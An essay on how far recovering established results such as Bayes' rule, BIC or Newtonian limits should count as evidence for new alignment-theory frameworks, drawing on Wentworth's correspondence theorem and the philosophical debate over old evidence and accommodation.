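Many researchers consider recovery a requirement for any better theory. Alignment researchers call this Egan's law, after the science-fiction writer Greg Egan's line "it all adds up to normality". In *Egan's Theorem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that even if the laws of physics changed completely tomorrow, a complete theory would have to explain why the old laws had worked until then.

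Philosophers have a close equivalent in Heinz Post's generalized correspondence principle. As *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) quotes it, a new theory should account for its predecessor's success by "degenerating" into it under the conditions where tests have confirmed the predecessor well. Because the principle covers only those conditions, it doesn't require a framework to agree with Bayesian decision theory about the Ellsberg urns, where people dispute whether a single probability is appropriate.

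Wentworth wanted to turn the law into a theorem. Given a pattern in the data that is unlikely to be chance, any model should either have a property that corresponds to the pattern or be open to strict improvement. *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework* proves a version of this for one class of models. A maximum-entropy model takes a list of measured averages and chooses the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond them. For features f with averages μ, that distribution is

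P(x) = e^(λ·(f(x) − μ)) / Z, where Z is the minimum over λ of Σ e^(λ·(f(x) − μ))

and λ holds one weight for each feature. Suppose an old model uses features f₁, a new model uses features f₂, and all the measured averages are correct. The proof has three steps:

1. Score each model by the average log probability it gives to real data. Because the averages are correct, the exponent averages to zero, so the score is −ln Z and a smaller Z is better.
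2. Build a third model with both sets of features. Its Z is a minimum over λ₁ and λ₂ together, while the new model's Z is the same minimum with λ₁ held at zero. Extra freedom can't raise a minimum, so the third model scores at least as well as the new one.
3. If the third model scores strictly better, we have improved on the new model. If the scores are equal and the minimum is unique, then λ₁ = 0 and the third model is the new model. The third model matches the old averages by construction, so the new one must have matched them already.

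For example, suppose it rains on 20% of days and a shop sells umbrellas on 20% of days. A new model uses only these two figures and treats rain and sales as independent, so it predicts that both or neither will happen on 68% of days. The old model uses only the fact that this happens on 90% of days. The new model predicts slightly better, with an average loss of 1.00 nats per day against 1.02, but a model with all three figures has a loss of 0.80. If the true share had been 68%, the new model would already have implied the old model's figure, and adding that figure would not have improved its predictions.

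### Is the theorem trivial?

Wentworth admits that without the mathematics, the result "seems kind of trivial". The theorem assumes perfectly accurate averages, so each model is a collection of facts known with certainty, and adding a fact helps unless the others already imply it. Wentworth defends the result by noting that the proof constructs the better model instead of just asserting that one exists. The features can also be subtle, since an infinite list of averages can express that two quantities are independent.

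Two frameworks can also match at a recovery point and then diverge when new evidence arrives. Wentworth's example of this kind of divergence uses the standard normal curve, whose average fourth power is 3. Adding an explicit constraint that fixes this average at 3 doesn't change the curve. But if we then learn that the average sixth power is 12, not the normal curve's 15, the model with the constraint keeps its fourth-power average at 3, while that average can change in the model without it.

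A commenter on the maximum-entropy post asked whether Egan's law also means that old policies remain right. The theorem doesn't imply this. Wentworth replied that if people tried two interventions and one worked better by some measure, a new theory has to reproduce that result. The commenter preferred to use the law as a warning sign against theories that lead to something like paralysis or fanaticism.

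The same commenter pointed out that people disagree about what counts as data, which matters greatly for alignment frameworks. The exact free energy of a model is a number, so a theory that gets it wrong has failed in Wentworth's sense. Bayes' rule is a standard for reasoning, so it can't be checked against data in the same way. Someone who thinks it is the right standard only for an agent with a trustworthy prior won't accept that every successor must reproduce it, and the theorem gives them no reason to.

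On *Egan's Theorem*, another commenter objected that nothing guarantees a simple translation between two theories of the same data. Wentworth replied that if one model compresses a terabyte to a gigabyte and another compresses it to 500 megabytes, there should be either a relationship between them that we can state without decompressing the data, or a third model that compresses the data further. The commenter answered that attempts to formalize this tended to produce counterexamples, and Wentworth conceded that it was unclear what the relationship should be.

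*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later gave a partial answer for two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its hidden variables are a function of the other's. These conditions are needed because equal predictions aren't enough by themselves, which partly supports the commenter.

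Recovering established results may be only weak evidence for a theory, even if it is required. *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) treats reproducing the results of current theories as a criterion for accepting a new one. But Jaksland (2020), in *The multiple realizability of general relativity in quantum gravity*, argues that a theory could recover general relativity while being completely wrong about what underlies it. Three approaches to gravity obtain Einstein's equations from ingredients so generic that many different underlying theories could supply them. Jaksland concludes that string theory's recovery of general relativity doesn't guarantee that string theory is on the right track. The likelihood ratio is low because too many unsound theories would also pass the test.

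### Evidence that everyone already had

Bayes' rule and BIC were familiar long before anyone proposed the frameworks that recover them. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesian accounts of evidence can't handle such cases. If a fact e is already certain when someone introduces theory T, then P(e) = 1 and P(e|T) = 1, so

P(T|e) = P(T) × 1/1 = P(T)

and e can't support T. Yet Mercury's orbit supported general relativity, although astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century.

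A recovery is a theorem, and the probability axioms give every theorem a probability of 1. An ideal Bayesian who understood the definitions would already know that the recovery holds, and would learn nothing from the proof.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, attributes the problem of old evidence to the assumption of logical omniscience. On this view, Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that his theory accounted for Mercury's orbit. A Bayesian theory should therefore allow people to be unsure of logical truths. Garber finds it absurd that someone who doesn't know the smallest prime above a million should count as irrational, while someone who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds should not. Logical induction is a theory of reasoners who are unsure of logical truths, and whose probability for a theorem can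 rise when a proof appears.

Garber makes an exception for someone who constructs a hypothesis specifically to account for a fact and knows from the start that it will, because that person doesn't later discover the connection. By that standard, a theorist who defines a framework as a generalization of Bayes' rule learns little from recovering Bayes' rule.

Other Bayesians think Glymour's problem doesn't need such an elaborate solution. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes it to an elementary error. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects Garber's approach and says there is a straightforward classical solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Howson's earlier answer, which is to use the probabilities we would have if we didn't know the fact. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*,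 doubts that we can make coherent sense of those probabilities.

The doubt is well founded for alignment frameworks, because someone who had never heard of Bayes' rule is unlikely to have invented infra-Bayesianism. A more workable question is how many of the other definitions a theorist might reasonably have chosen would also have yielded the old result. The answer gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio's denominator without requiring anyone to imagine forgetting Bayes' rule.

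### Facts used to build a theory

Garber's exception belongs to an older dispute. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that an already known fact can still be novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem that guided the theory's construction. In the strictest version of this view, a theory gets no support from facts that its author built it to fit. Ronald Giere defended the strict version by arguing that such facts had no chance of refuting the theory.

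The strict version is too strong. Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. If we estimate the share from a large sample, that sample strongly supports the estimate, even though we used it to build the estimate.

Worrall distinguishes support for a general theory from support for a specific version of it. A physicist can measure the bright and dark fringes that sodium light makes after passing through two slits, and calculate the light's wavelength from them. The fringes are conclusive evidence for that wavelength to anyone who already accepts that light is a wave, but they give no one else a reason to accept the wave theory. In the same way, a creationist can say that God made the rocks with fossil-like patterns already in them. The fossils then support that version of creationism over others, but they don't support creationism itself.

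On Worrall's account, a fact can support the general theory in two ways. The physicist can predict it after using a different experiment to fix the wavelength, or it can follow naturally from the theory's central idea. The periodic, apparent backward motion of Mars across the sky supports Copernicus in the second way, even though astronomers had known about it for centuries. In his system it happens because the Earth overtakes Mars, whereas Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy needed a specially fitted extra circle to produce it.

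On this account, how much a fact supports a theory depends on whether a theorist needed the fact to arrive at the theory, not whether the theorist happened to use it. Two people who reach the same theory by different routes therefore have the same evidence for it. Worrall calls the view logical because the support depends on the relation between theory and fact.

Engineers add the penalty in KL-regularized training to keep a model close to its base policy, so, as with the wavelength, finding imitation at high τ shows only that the penalty works. The coefficient in BIC is more like the backward motion of Mars, because Watanabe's volume calculation gives d/2 when the loss is quadratic without using it as an input. But passing Worrall's test isn't enough to make a recovery strong evidence, because the cruder rule based on the Fisher rank also gives d/2.

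How a theorist arrived at a definition can still be a useful clue for people who can't judge the logical relation directly. Suppose an unsound definition has a 10% chance of yielding Bayes' rule, and a theorist tries 22 such definitions independently and publishes only one that works. The chance that at least one works is 90%, so for a reader who sees only that a recovery exists, the factor by which it raises the odds that the definition is sound falls from 10 to 1.1. A reader who can study the definition and its near variants doesn't need to know how many drafts the theorist discarded.

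The choice of rival matters too. Alan Musgrave held that a fact supports a theory only if the theory's best rival doesn't also entail it. Worrall objects that the precession of the equinoxes, a slow wobble in the Earth's axis, supports both Newton's theory and Einstein's because both account for it, and that it is irrelevant only when we compare the two. Likewise, Bayesianism yields Bayes' rule with certainty, so recovering the rule can't be evidence for infra-Bayesianism over Bayesianism. For the same reason, recovering the endpoints that soft optimizers share can't be evidence for one of them over another.

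### How easy is the recovery, and how near is it?

Some unsound frameworks are right at the recovery point and go wrong only in the new cases they are meant for, so they always pass a recovery test. If they make up a share s of all unsound frameworks, the likelihood ratio from a successful recovery can't exceed 1/s. If s is 60%, for example, a recovery multiplies the odds that a framework is sound by at most 1.7, even if every other unsound framework would fail.

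Many different theories can recover the same established result, as kinetic energy shows. The formula ½m₀v²(1 + 10(v/c)²) reduces to Newton's at low speed, just as Einstein's does. At half the speed of light, it exceeds Newton's value by 250%, while Einstein's exceeds it by 23.8%. Replacing the 10 with any other number leaves the low-speed limit unchanged, so recovering Newton's formula can't distinguish between these alternatives, but measuring the first correction to it would rule out nearly all of them.

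The two questions give different answers for recoveries of the same grade:

| Recovery | Grade | How easily could an unsound framework show it? | How near is it to the intended cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule from infra-Bayesianism | Exact | Very easily: an agent that assumes the best case also does | Far: one distribution leaves no Knightian uncertainty |
| Nash equilibrium from reflective oracles | Exact | Less easily: a consistent oracle might not have existed | Near: the aim is agents that reason about one another |
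| Probability axioms from logical induction | Asymptotic | Fairly easily: an earlier algorithm also becomes coherent | Far: the aim is good beliefs before the proofs arrive |
| BIC from singular learning theory | Exact coefficient, asymptotic approximation | Easily: half the Fisher rank gives the same penalty | Far: neural networks are not regular |
| Bayes' rule from KL-regularized training | Structural | Almost always: it holds for any policy with the same possible answers | Unclear until someone measures the likelihoods |

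The entry for reflective oracles deserves some caution because players who respond optimally to correct predictions of one another are in a Nash equilibrium by definition. The recovery therefore supports the framework only through the proof that a consistent oracle exists.

Structural recovery ranks last on ease, unless independent measurements of the quantities in the equation bear out its predictions.

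### Does exact recovery always outrank asymptotic recovery?

There is a reasonable case that an exact recovery should raise confidence more than an asymptotic one. An exact recovery leaves no error to explain away, and one clear counterexample would refute it. An asymptotic recovery allows any behaviour over any finite period, so no finite record can refute it. Bad methods can also recover a result asymptotically, as Hodges' estimator does.

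However, exact recovery can be true by stipulation. Any absurd procedure, such as setting beliefs by horoscope, recovers Bayes' rule exactly if we add a parameter that switches the procedure to Bayes' rule at zero. Similarly, using horoscopes for the first billion observations and Bayes' rule afterwards recovers Bayes' rule in the limit. The stipulation is obvious in these examples, but a definition can contain an old result less visibly, as the infra-Bayesian update does when the offset cancels.

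An asymptotic recovery, by contrast, may need a theorem that could have turned out false. The logical induction criterion implies the probability axioms in the limit, but it wasn't obvious that a computable market could meet the criterion until Garrabrant and colleagues constructed one.

The difficulty of proving a recovery isn't a reliable guide to how much it should raise confidence in a framework. Watanabe's formula rests on a deep theorem, the resolution of singularities, but recovering BIC from the formula requires only calculating the volume of an ellipsoid. The theorem is needed for singular models, where there is no BIC to recover. Difficulty counts as evidence for a framework only if it reflects how many alternative definitions would have failed to recover the result.

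Exact recovery is therefore not always stronger evidence for a framework than asymptotic recovery, though it often provides a stronger guarantee. An engineer who wants Bayesian behaviour can get it immediately by giving an infra-Bayesian agent a single distribution, whereas no general method can calculate the time after which a logical inductor's price for a theorem will stay above 90 cents.
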